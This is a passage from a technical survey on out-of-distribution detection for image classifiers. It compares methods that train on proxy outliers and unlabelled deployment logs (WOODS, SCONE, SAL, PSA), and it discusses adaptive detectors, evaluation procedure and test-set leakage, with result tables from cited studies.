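Mining makes this problem worse. Suppose 1% of a collection shows known classes, and the builder keeps the 10% of images that look most like those classes. Nearly all the images of known classes will be among those kept, so their share rises to almost 10%. Removing every image that the classifier recognises with high confidence would remove many of them, but also many of the near outliers that mining is meant to find. Someone therefore has to look at the selected images or check their labels. Unlabelled deployment samples present the same difficulty.

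In some fields a large proxy collection doesn't exist. Hofmann and colleagues mention translation from languages with few speakers and recordings of faulty machines, which are scarce because machines rarely fail. Generic substitutes can be almost useless in such fields, because pictures of unrelated objects provide no information about a defect such as a scratch. When Liznerski and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as outliers for detecting defects in screws, bottles and other products, AUROC was about 70% with hypersphere classification and 66% with a binary classifier, and adding more photographs barely helped. A specialised method without such outliers reached about 99%. Adding artificial damage to pictures of intact products is closer to the real task, and several successful defect detectors do this.

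80 Million Tiny Images, the standard outlier collection for CIFAR experiments, is no longer available. Its creators, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, withdrew it in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures. The creators had gathered the images automatically by searching the web for a long list of nouns. They explained that the collection was too large and its pictures too small to check by hand, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Some later papers still used it, including a 2022 paper by Liznerski and colleagues.

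Other researchers switched to Tiny ImageNet or OpenImages, which makes their results hard to compare with those from 2018. These replacements contain larger photographs that researchers have to shrink to 32 × 32 pixels, which can introduce cues that the original collection didn't have. The number of images matters less, since 50,000 varied images did almost as well as the usual sample.

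## Training on samples from deployment

Once the photo app is in use, its log contains the outliers that proxy collections and generators can only approximate. The builder can pay someone to label them, or train on the log without labels.

### Labelled outliers

Labelled outliers can go straight into a background class, which works best if later uploads follow the same distribution.

Most of the work in training on deployment samples is finding the outliers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are outliers, and an existing detector flags 60 of them along with 5% of the ordinary photographs. Someone who checks only the flagged uploads looks at 555 images instead of 10,000 and finds 60 outliers. But the new detector is then trained only on outliers that the old one already flagged. The other 40 are among the unflagged uploads, where only about one image in 236 is an outlier.

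A detector can learn a known kind of outlier from a few labelled examples if its network starts with good features. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan showed this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as outliers. A large pretrained image network reached an AUROC of about 96% without any training outliers. One labelled picture from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes raised this to 98.7%, and ten pictures per class raised it to 99.46%. They called the method few-shot outlier exposure, but its training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, which the 2018 definition of outlier exposure excludes.

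### A comparison on apple leaves

Shah's apple-leaf study compares several ways of using labelled outliers, on data from outside the usual benchmarks. It covers 15,675 orchard photographs in five classes: scab, healthy, frog-eye leaf spot, rust and powdery mildew. The classifier, a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights, was trained on 8,527 of these photographs. The test outliers were 8,041 pictures of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers.

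Shah had no deployment log, so the training outliers were proxies from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Shah trained on 1,600 of them and kept 400 for validation.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC: cars | AUROC: textures | AUROC: flowers | FPR95: cars | FPR95: textures | FPR95: flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
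| Same classifier, energy score | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Explicit outlier class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

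Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which gives each disease class equal weight. For energy fine-tuning, Shah set the two margins at the plain classifier's median energies on validation leaves and validation outliers. The fine-tuned network assigned one leaf an energy of −9.4 and one flower an energy of −1.4.

Shah treats the explicit outlier class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it assumes known and labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures, also labelled as outliers. The difference in scores may instead come from the training. The network with the extra class was trained again from ImageNet weights and had separate yes-or-no outputs, while the other two methods fine-tuned an already trained softmax classifier at a low learning rate. We cannot tell from this comparison which of these differences produced the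 near-perfect scores.

The test was also easy in that all the in-distribution images are close views of apple leaves and none of the outliers are. A network can separate the two groups without learning anything about disease. An apple leaf with an unfamiliar disease would be a much harder test.

The plain classifier's features already contained some of the information needed to detect outliers before it was trained on any. When Shah scored flowers by their feature distance to the five nearest training leaves, this classifier reached an AUROC of 81%, about the same as outlier exposure with the softmax score. Energy fine-tuning raised the distance score's AUROC to 98%. The study's text and results table disagree about the AUROC of the plain softmax score on flowers (58% and 41.5%), so small differences in this study deserve little weight.

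### What an unlabelled log can teach

Without labels, the builder has clean CIFAR-10 photographs and a log that mixes ordinary photographs with outliers. Let *r(x)* = *p<sub>in</sub>(x)/p<sub>out</sub>(x)*, the inverse of the earlier density ratio, so that ordinary inputs have high values. If a share π of the log consists of outliers, the density of the log is

$$p_{\text{log}}(x)=(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

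A classifier that learns to tell CIFAR-10 from the log can recover the ratio of those two densities. Dividing the top and bottom by *p<sub>out</sub>(x)* gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{log}}(x)}=\frac{r}{(1-\pi)\,r+\pi}=\frac{1}{(1-\pi)+\pi/r}$$

As *r* rises, π/*r* falls and the whole fraction rises. The classifier therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the true ratio does, even though nobody has labeled any outliers.

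| Outlier share π | Ordinary input, *r* = 9 | Likely outlier, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.00 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any positive share of outliers in the log gives the same ranking of inputs, but the gap between the scores of outliers and in-distribution inputs shrinks as the share falls. If the log contains no outliers, the two datasets have the same distribution and there is nothing to learn.

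A smaller contrast between in-distribution and logged data takes more data to detect. Consider a kind of image that makes up 1% of in-distribution data and 10% of outliers, so *r* = 0.1. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs contain about 10 such images. A thousand logged images contain about 55 if half the log consists of outliers, and the difference is obvious. If only 5% of the log consists of outliers, they contain about 14.5, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. With 100,000 images in each group, the counts are about 1,000 and 1,450, and the difference is clear.

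The derivation assumes that the ordinary part of the log follows the same distribution as the clean data. If phone users' photos of frogs are more poorly lit than those in CIFAR-10, the classifier can also separate the two datasets by lighting.

### From novelty detection to WOODS

Blanchard, Lee and Scott developed this idea in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010). They treated the problem as binary classification between clean and unlabelled data, with a fixed limit on false alarms. Let α be the share of clean data that the detector flags and *D* the share of outliers it catches. The share of the log that it flags is

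$$F=(1-\pi)\,\alpha+\pi D$$

If 10% of the images in the deployment log are outliers (π), and the detector flags 80% of the outliers (*D*) and 5% of the normal images (α), it flags 12.5% of the log (*F*). The builder can measure α on clean data and *F* on the log. Among rules with the same α, the one that flags the most log images also catches the most outliers, so the builder can identify that rule without knowing π.

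The formula also shows why errors in *F* matter more when outliers are rare. An error of one percentage point in *F* corresponds to an error of 1/π points in *D*, which is 10 points if a tenth of the log consists of outliers and 100 points if a hundredth does.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, adapted the approach to neural networks that also have to classify. Their method, WOODS, flags an input if its energy is above zero. Training minimises the share of log images with negative energy, subject to limits on false alarms and on the classification loss. Counting images gives no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces each count with a smooth curve. With *x̃<sub>i</sub>* for the *m* log images and *x<sub>j</sub>* for the *n* labelled ones, the problem is

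$$\min\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{1+e^{wE(\tilde x_i)}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-wE(x_j)}}\le\alpha,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_j,y_j)\le\tau$$

The network learns the slope *w* during training. If *w* = 1, a log image with an energy of −3 contributes 0.95 to the first sum, and one with an energy of 3 contributes 0.05. The first sum therefore trains the network to flag every log image, including the frogs. The limit on false alarms counteracts this, because the network cannot flag the logged frogs without also flagging the labelled ones.

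WOODS enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns them into penalties that grow while the network violates them:

1. Start from a trained classifier.
2. Draw a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of log images, and calculate the three averages.
3. For each limit that the network exceeds by *u*, add λ*u* + β*u*²/2 to the loss. With *u* = 0.03, λ = 1 and β = 10, this adds 0.0345.
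4. After each epoch, raise λ for every limit that the network still exceeds, and multiply β by a constant if the excess is large.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 5% and τ to twice the original classifier's loss. For CIFAR-100, they used half of the 50,000 training images as labelled data and the other half as the ordinary part of the log. Outliers made up 10% of the log. They built a separate log for each of five outlier datasets and tested each network on the outliers from its own log. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector misses.

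| Training | Average FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No log, Mahalanobis score | 59.63% | 75.96% |
| Outlier exposure on the log | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| Energy training on the log | 19.72% | 73.46% |
| WOODS | 11.53% | 74.79% |

Outlier exposure treats the whole deployment log as outliers, although 90% of its samples belong to known classes, and loses more than four points of accuracy. It still detects outliers far better than the best method that doesn't use a log. Training on the right outliers therefore helped much more than carefully handling the mixture of known classes and outliers.

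Katz-Samuels and colleagues did use some labels in the experiment. They used a validation set to choose settings, and it contained known outliers from the same distribution as the log's outliers. A builder with only an unlabelled log would have to label some of it or choose the settings another way.

### When the log has few outliers, or the wrong ones

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also built logs whose outliers were random web pictures, and varied the share of outliers. They tested on more web pictures, which match the log's outliers, and on pictures of house numbers, which do not. The figures are again FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data.

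| Outlier share in the log | Web pictures, outlier exposure | Web pictures, WOODS | House numbers, outlier exposure | House numbers, WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.33% | 62.48% | 80.21% | 74.54% |
| 10% | 72.18% | 55.51% | 79.56% | 71.67% |
| 50% | 53.70% | 45.00% | 68.80% | 69.41% |
| 100% | 44.29% | 45.61% | 46.45% | 62.13% |

WOODS has a clear advantage when outliers are rare. If the collection contains only outliers, plain outlier exposure is slightly better on web pictures and much better on house numbers, so a builder who has a clean proxy collection has little reason to use WOODS.

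The results on house numbers also show that WOODS depends heavily on the log containing the same kind of outliers as later use. When outliers made up a tenth of the log, WOODS missed 0.52% of house numbers if those outliers were house numbers and 71.67% if they were web pictures. The network in the second case trained for half as many epochs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A variant of WOODS that replaces the energy score with a small separate network lowered average FPR95 to 7.80% when the outliers in the log matched those in the test. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected this variant to do worse on outliers missing from the log, and observed this in some experiments. The energy score works to some extent without any outliers, so WOODS doesn't depend entirely on those in the log.

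Their theoretical guarantee extends a theorem by Blanchard, Lee and Scott to losses that can be used to train a network. The trained detector's loss on outliers exceeds the best possible loss by at most a term that is proportional to 1/π and shrinks as the datasets grow. The theorem requires a limit on how flexibly the network can fit data. Large networks can memorise random labels, so the theorem alone guarantees little for them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that weight decay, a low learning rate and the classification task limit the network's flexibility.

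Shah tried WOODS on a pool of 1,505 apple leaves and the same 1,600 ImageNet-O pictures, this time without labels marking the outliers. AUROC was 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers, which is 7 to 19 points below energy fine-tuning with labels. The flowers result was also below the 79.4% that separate yes-or-no outputs achieved without outliers. Outliers made up about half of this pool. Shah expects a higher share in real logs, and therefore better results, but in a photo app the share is more likely to be far lower.

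Training was also unstable. With Shah's initial settings, the penalty factor β for false alarms grew beyond 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ordinary leaves rose from −8 towards 0. Shah fixed this by reducing the step size for λ from 0.1 to 0.001, loosening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10%, and capping β at 5.

### Altered pictures of known classes

WOODS assumes that everything in the log is either ordinary or a true outlier. Real logs also contain covariate-shifted inputs, such as a photograph of a truck in fog. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and built a log of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 50% CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise and 10% house numbers. The goal was to flag the house numbers and still classify the noisy photographs correctly.

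| Training | Accuracy on noisy photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log, energy score | 75.05% | 94.84% | 35.59% |
| No log, Mahalanobis score | 75.05% | 94.84% | 12.89% |
| Outlier exposure on the log | 37.61% | 94.68% | 0.84% |
| Energy training on the log | 20.74% | 90.22% | 0.86% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |

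All three earlier methods that trained on the log detected nearly every house number, but they also learned to reject noise. WOODS lost 22 points of accuracy on noisy photographs, a drop that did not show up on CIFAR-10's own test set.

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, changes one number in WOODS. Labelled photographs must have an energy below a negative margin η instead of below zero, so the network has to produce much larger logits for a clean frog. If a noisy frog has similar features, its logits are also likely to stay high, with the correct class highest. SCONE still trains the network to flag the noisy frog, but the limit on the clean one has priority.

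The size of the margin matters. Accuracy on noisy photographs was 58.47% with η = −2 and 84.69% with η = −10. With η = −20, accuracy was no better, and FPR95 rose from 10.86% to 19.04%.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of the argument for two classes. Suppose every altered input lies within a distance δ of a clean input of the same class in feature space, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If the network classifies every clean input correctly with an energy below η, it also classifies every altered input correctly, provided that

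$$\eta<-\log 2-\tfrac12L\delta$$

With *L* = 2 and δ = 3, the margin must be below −3.69. The proof supports the claim about accuracy but does not cover outlier detection. It simplifies the network by making the second logit the negative of the first. The energy is then −log(*e<sup>a</sup>* + *e*<sup>−*a*</sup>), which is at most −log 2, so a detector that flags only positive energies would accept every input.

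SCONE's detection results are also weaker than its accuracy results. On house numbers, it was only two points better than the Mahalanobis score, which needed no log. When the outliers were cropped scenes, SCONE missed 10.23% of them and the plain energy score missed 8.26%. In a larger test with 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE's accuracy on noisy photographs was 65.34%, compared with 44.46% for WOODS, but its FPR95 was also higher, at 27.13% compared with 10.50%. Someone who wants a person to review every image of a familiar object in poor conditions, such as a truck in fog, may prefer WOODS.

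### Filtering the log before training

Another approach first picks out likely outliers, then trains on them as if somebody had labelled them. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) introduces such a method, called SAL (Separate And Learn). Its filter uses gradients, which describe how training on an image would change the network's weights:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
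2. For each log image, treat the predicted class as the label and calculate the gradient of the classification loss.
3. Subtract the average gradient of the labelled data.
4. Find the single direction along which the resulting vectors are largest overall, known as the top singular vector.
5. Square each vector's length along that direction, and keep the images with the highest values as candidate outliers.
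6. Train a binary classifier to separate the labelled data from the candidates.

In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) calls the filter's output a gradient SVD (singular value decomposition) score. Suppose three ordinary photographs have the vectors (0.3, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.3), and two outliers have (3, 0.1) and (2.5, −0.2). The top direction is almost horizontal, so the ordinary photographs score below 0.1, while the outliers score about 9 and 6.

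SAL has error bounds for both stages. The filter makes few mistakes under the theory's conditions, and a classifier trained on its candidates generalises to new inputs from the same mixture. The filter depends on outliers having gradients unlike those of ordinary images and on the log containing enough outliers to determine the top direction.

The second condition can fail when the log contains few outliers. Suppose outliers have a gradient of 3 in one direction, while the gradients of ordinary images vary in another direction with an average squared length of 0.1. In a log of 1,000 images with 100 outliers, the squared lengths add up to 900 in the outliers' direction and 90 in the other, so the filter finds the outliers. With 10 outliers, the totals are 90 and 99, so the filter follows the variation among ordinary images instead and selects unusual images of frogs and trucks as candidates.

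### Recovering the known classes

A log also contains new pictures of the known classes, which could help the classifier if somebody could identify them. Semantically coherent out-of-distribution detection, a benchmark setting from 2021, makes identifying them part of the task. The unlabelled pool for CIFAR-10 is Tiny ImageNet, which includes many animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10's classes. The benchmark also labels test pictures by their content instead of their source, so a Tiny ImageNet picture of a known class counts as in-distribution, and a detector cannot do well just by recognising which collection a picture came from.

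Earlier methods group labelled and unlabelled images into clusters. If labelled frogs make up a large enough share of a cluster, these methods label every other image in it as a frog for training. They treat any unlabelled images not assigned to a class this way as outliers. The network's features are poor early in training, so many of these labels are wrong, and the network then trains on them.

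Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add the option of leaving an image out. Their method, PSA, trains on labelled data for 30 epochs and records how the negative energies are distributed. It then sorts the pool for CIFAR-10 at every epoch:

- An image that scores above the 90th percentile of the labelled data joins the class that the network predicts.
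- An image that scores below the 30th percentile becomes an outlier.
- The network ignores every image in between.

Another loss term pulls images of the same class together in feature space and treats all outliers as one extra class. Finally, PSA trains the network again on the samples selected in the last epoch.

The table gives each method's FPR95, the share of outliers it misses, averaged over six sets of test outliers. All the methods use the softmax score. UDG and ET-OOD are the earlier clustering methods.

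| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm, no pool | 46.57% | 82.58% |
| Outlier exposure on the whole pool | 50.53% | 80.06% |
| UDG | 36.22% | 75.45% |
| ET-OOD | 22.79% | 76.90% |
| PSA | 13.06% | 60.37% |

Treating the whole pool as outliers was worse on CIFAR-10 than using no pool. Much of PSA's gain comes from ignoring the uncertain images. When Peng and colleagues forced every image into one group or the other, FPR95 rose from 13.06% to 20.49%. PSA's lead over ET-OOD depends on the score used. With a modified energy score that ET-OOD's developers introduced, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 7.60% for PSA and 8.53% for ET-OOD.

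PSA correctly recovered 1,897 images of known classes. Of the images it assigned to those classes, 80% belonged there, compared with 14% for ET-OOD. In PSA's outlier group, 84,235 images (92.9%) were true outliers. The group also included about 6,400 images of known classes, more than three times as many as PSA recovered, and the network learned to treat them as outliers.

Poorly chosen percentiles can make the detector far worse than an ordinary classifier without the pool. With 60 and 2 in place of 90 and 30, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 87.35%, compared with 46.03% for the ordinary classifier. Peng and colleagues found this using labelled test outliers, which a builder with only a log would not have, so the builder could make the same mistake without noticing.

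### Waiting for the data, and keeping them

A deployment log is empty on the day of release, when the builder knows least about the users. If the app receives 1,000 uploads a day and one in a hundred is an outlier, logging 1,000 outliers takes 100 days. Until then the app needs a detector that relies on in-distribution data or proxy outliers. By the time the log is large enough, its oldest images may no longer represent current use.

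Storing uploaded images can create privacy problems. The images may show faces, addresses or medical conditions, and permission to classify a picture does not necessarily include permission to keep it for training. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Images that users uploaded by accident may be useful outliers but also especially private. A builder can store feature vectors instead, but these may still reveal something about the picture, and they cannot be used to train the early layers of the network.

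### Detectors that keep adapting

A detector can also learn from each input as it arrives. *OODD* (2025) does this without retraining the network. During testing, it keeps a limited dictionary of feature vectors from the inputs that look most like outliers, and compares later inputs with them. The dictionary starts with artificial outliers generated from in-distribution data. If users begin to upload house numbers and the detector recognises a few as outliers, it can use those to detect the rest.

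The same feedback can amplify mistakes. If the detector adds several unusual frogs to the dictionary, later frogs will lie close to them, score as more outlying and be added too. A detector that instead adds accepted inputs to its in-distribution data can gradually learn to accept outliers. An attacker could upload pictures chosen to make the detector fail.

Even an adaptive threshold can miss most outliers. Suppose the builder resets it every week so that the detector flags 5% of recent uploads. This works while outliers make up 1% of uploads. If a new feature in the app raises their share to 20%, the detector can catch at most a quarter of them, however well it ranks the inputs.

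More unlabelled data will not always reveal the problem, as the example in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* showed. The builder can use a fixed set of labelled photographs to check after every update whether the detector has started to reject known classes. To find out whether it has started to accept outliers, someone has to label a random sample of the recent uploads it accepted.

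## Testing a detector and comparing the families

An error rate measures how one detector performs on one set of outliers. To judge whether that rate will hold for the photo app, the builder needs to know how closely the test outliers resemble future uploads and whether they influenced the detector's training or settings.

### A test procedure

For the photo app, the test could run as follows:

1. List the kinds of input that the detector should flag, such as house numbers and unfamiliar animals. List separately the altered pictures of known classes that it should accept, such as sketches of horses or trucks in fog.
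2. Collect a test set for each kind, and remove every picture of a known class from the outlier sets.
3. Assign each source of outliers to training, validation or testing, so that no source serves two purposes. Put the test outliers aside.
4. Train all the detectors with the same network, schedule and image processing.
5. Choose every setting on validation outliers or in-distribution data.
6. Set one threshold on held-out in-distribution photographs, and keep it for every outlier set.
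7. Report the share of outliers missed in each set, near and far separately. Also report the false-alarm rate on fresh in-distribution photographs and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures of known classes.
8. Repeat the training several times from different random starting points.

Pictures of known classes are common in outlier sets. *OpenOOD* removed 1,207 of the 10,000 test images in Tiny ImageNet because they showed CIFAR-10 classes, and removed 2,502 for its CIFAR-100 benchmark. If these pictures had stayed in, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of known objects would seem to miss about 11% of the outliers on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 24% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

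Using a single threshold makes the test resemble real use, because an app has only one threshold and its builder has to set it before the outliers arrive. When outliers are the positive class, FPR95 uses a threshold that catches 95% of a particular outlier set, so the threshold can change from one set to the next. That is fine for comparing how well detectors rank inputs.

The size of the test set limits which differences are meaningful. If a detector misses a share *p* of *n* independent test outliers, the standard error of the measured rate is

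$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a detector with a miss rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 3 percentage points with 100 test outliers and 0.3 points with 10,000. A two-point difference between two detectors tested on 100 outliers could easily be due to chance.

### How leakage flatters a method

A developer can tune a detector on the test outliers without training on any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues criticised two earlier methods for this. ODIN, published in 2018, used settings chosen separately for each source of outliers. In the same year, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on outliers generated by a GAN, training and tuning a new network for every test distribution.

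An invented example shows how much this can help. A detector has two possible settings, and the table gives the share of outliers it misses.

| Setting | House numbers | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Best setting for each set | 10% | 20% | 15% |

With either setting alone, the detector misses 35% of outliers on average. Tuning the setting separately for each kind of outlier lowers the reported average to 15%, but the app couldn't match that because it would have to know which kind of outlier an upload was before choosing the setting.

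The GAN method gave mixed results when Hendrycks and colleagues reran it without separate tuning, although its default settings may also have suited the network poorly. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found a similar sensitivity in ODIN in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, ODIN's AUROC was higher than the plain softmax score's on shrunken scene images (96.2% against 94.9%) but lower on textures (83.8% against 91.4%). They averaged ODIN's results over five settings instead of reporting the best one, and judged it unstable.

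Testing on outliers from the same source as the training outliers has an even larger effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with OpenImages photographs as proxy outliers. It missed 1.3% of other OpenImages photographs but 84.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers therefore left OpenImages out of their averages.

In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) used different kinds of outlier for training and testing. Their benchmark has 158 datasets of recordings such as heartbeats, body movements and sounds, and each dataset in turn serves as in-distribution data. Other datasets of the same type are near outliers, and datasets of different types are far outliers. When they tested a detector on near outliers, they used only far outliers to train it, and vice versa.

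The original 2018 definition of outlier exposure requires the training and test outliers to come from separate datasets, although Lunardi and colleagues describe it as allowing the two to overlap. Their own rule is still stricter, because separate collections of web photographs can contain very similar pictures.

Even under this rule, a detector could learn a shortcut. The recordings differ in length and number of channels, so Lunardi and colleagues resample each outlier to the length of the in-distribution data and copy or drop channels to match its number of channels. Copied channels are identical, which is unlikely in real recordings with several sensors. A network trained on outliers with copied channels could learn to recognise the copying and use it to detect outliers from entirely different datasets. A builder can check for this by applying the same processing to some in-distribution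 recordings and counting how many the detector flags.

### A comparison with matched training

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran one of the best-controlled comparisons of training with and without proxy outliers. All the detectors used the same type of network except a Mahalanobis detector, for which they used its developers' published models. They also trained their outlier exposure and background-class models on the same schedule with the same OpenImages photographs. In-distribution data are the positive class, so the figures below give the share of outliers that each detector missed.

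| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, exposure | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 75.5% | 47.4% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | not tested | not tested |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
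| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.4% | 54.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Average | 53.0% | 15.2% | 67.6% | 35.0% |

They left out faces for CIFAR-100 because "man" and "woman" are among its classes.

The averages fell by 38 and 33 points, almost entirely because of far outliers. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, the seven miss rates fell by a total of about 265 points, and CIFAR-100 accounted for only 6 of those points. A different mix of test sets would have given a very different average. For CIFAR-100 and the web pictures alone, the average fell only from 56.9% to 48.2%.

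Shrinking the OpenImages photographs may have caused part of this pattern. A network could learn to associate traces of the shrinking with outliers. This would not help it detect CIFAR-100 or the web pictures, because they come from the same source as CIFAR-10. But both sets are also closer to CIFAR-10 in content, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The results also compare the two scores for a background class, *s<sub>1</sub>* (the probability that an input is not background) and *s<sub>2</sub>* (the top probability among the ordinary classes). On house numbers, *s<sub>1</sub>* missed 2.4% and *s<sub>2</sub>* missed 7.5%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, *s<sub>1</sub>* missed 72.0%, more than the plain classifier's 60.4%, while *s<sub>2</sub>* missed 55.2%. A CIFAR-100 photograph resembles CIFAR-10 more than it resembles OpenImages, so its *s<sub>1</sub>* is high and only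 a low *s<sub>2</sub>* can identify it as an outlier.

The choice of training loss made less difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged their results over five combinations of in-distribution data and proxy outliers. The plain classifier missed 60.8% of test outliers. Outlier exposure missed 19.5%, and a background class missed 19.3% to 19.6%, depending on the score. A classifier that shared its features with a separate yes-or-no output missed 18.4%.

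On CIFAR-10, training the yes-or-no output also improved the softmax score from the class outputs, because it changed the features that both tasks used. The class outputs learned only from ordinary classification, but their softmax score missed 29.3% of outliers, compared with 53.0% for a network trained without outliers. On CIFAR-100, the same arrangement barely helped, reducing the share of missed outliers from 67.6% to 67.2%.

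The Mahalanobis detector missed 36.7% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues used outliers from OpenImages to choose its input noise and to weight the network's layers, although the method is usually classed as needing no outliers. These results therefore do not show how well it works with in-distribution data alone.

### Outlier exposure at larger scale

Wang and colleagues began with the usual small benchmarks and then moved to ImageNet. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 300,000 random images as the proxy outliers. Outlier exposure raised the softmax score's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% across six test sets of house numbers, textures and scenes. Generalized ODIN, a strong alternative that trains without outliers, reached 97.2%, so exposure led it by 1.4 points, compared with 5.2 points over the softmax score.

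Another test is open-set recognition, where the detector trains on some classes of a dataset and has to flag examples from the rest. Exposure to example outliers raised AUROC from 91.8% to 96.3% on held-out CIFAR-10 classes but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.7% on held-out Tiny ImageNet classes.

For the larger test, Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and scored each image by its largest logit. They tried two proxy collections, Places (photographs of scenes) and YFCC15M (about 15 million photographs from Flickr). The test outliers were classes missing from ImageNet and held-out kinds of bird, car and aircraft, in easy and hard groups. The table gives AUROC.

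| Test images | No outliers | Exposure with Places | Exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen ImageNet classes, easy | 80.28% | 82.42% | 79.37% |
| Unseen ImageNet classes, hard | 75.05% | 75.58% | 72.55% |
| Unseen birds, easy | 88.29% | 79.16% | 75.19% |
| Unseen birds, hard | 79.33% | 73.83% | 70.28% |
| Unseen cars, easy | 94.03% | 91.02% | 84.03% |
| Unseen cars, hard | 82.24% | 78.69% | 71.34% |
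| Unseen aircraft, easy | 90.65% | 88.38% | 74.20% |
| Unseen aircraft, hard | 82.55% | 79.19% | 66.63% |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 67.92% | 61.77% | 64.12% |
| Artistic pictures of ImageNet classes | 86.71% | 80.53% | 82.01% |

Exposure with Places slightly improved detection of unseen ImageNet classes, but every other figure fell, in one case by 16 points. The images in the last two rows show known classes in an altered form, so a lower AUROC there is a failure only if the builder wants to flag such images. A builder who wants the classifier to label a painted horse as a horse may prefer a detector that cannot distinguish the painting from an ordinary photograph.

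The explanation Wang and colleagues give is that the proxy outliers resembled the test outliers on the small benchmarks but not on the large ones. To measure the resemblance, they computed features for both groups, scaled them to length 1, and found the *K* proxy outliers closest to each test outlier. With features *z<sub>i</sub>* for the *n* test outliers and *a<sub>ik</sub>* for the *k*-th closest proxy, the distance between the collections is

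$$\text{Dist}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(z_i,a_{ik})$$

Detection got worse as this distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks, and a second measure of distance gave the same result. In the small experiments, the training images closest to individual test outliers came from the proxy collection, so the network had been trained to give uncertain predictions on similar images. In the large experiments, the closest image came from the proxy collection only some of the time.

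Wang and colleagues also replaced the 300,000 images with YFCC15M photographs on the small benchmarks, but detection did not surpass the original exposure results. A different and much larger collection therefore does not always improve detection, even for CIFAR-10. The evidence is mostly a correlation over a few proxy collections. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet also increases the number of classes from ten to a thousand, and many of the large benchmark's outliers differ from known classes only in fine details, so the distance between proxies and test outliers may be one of several causes.

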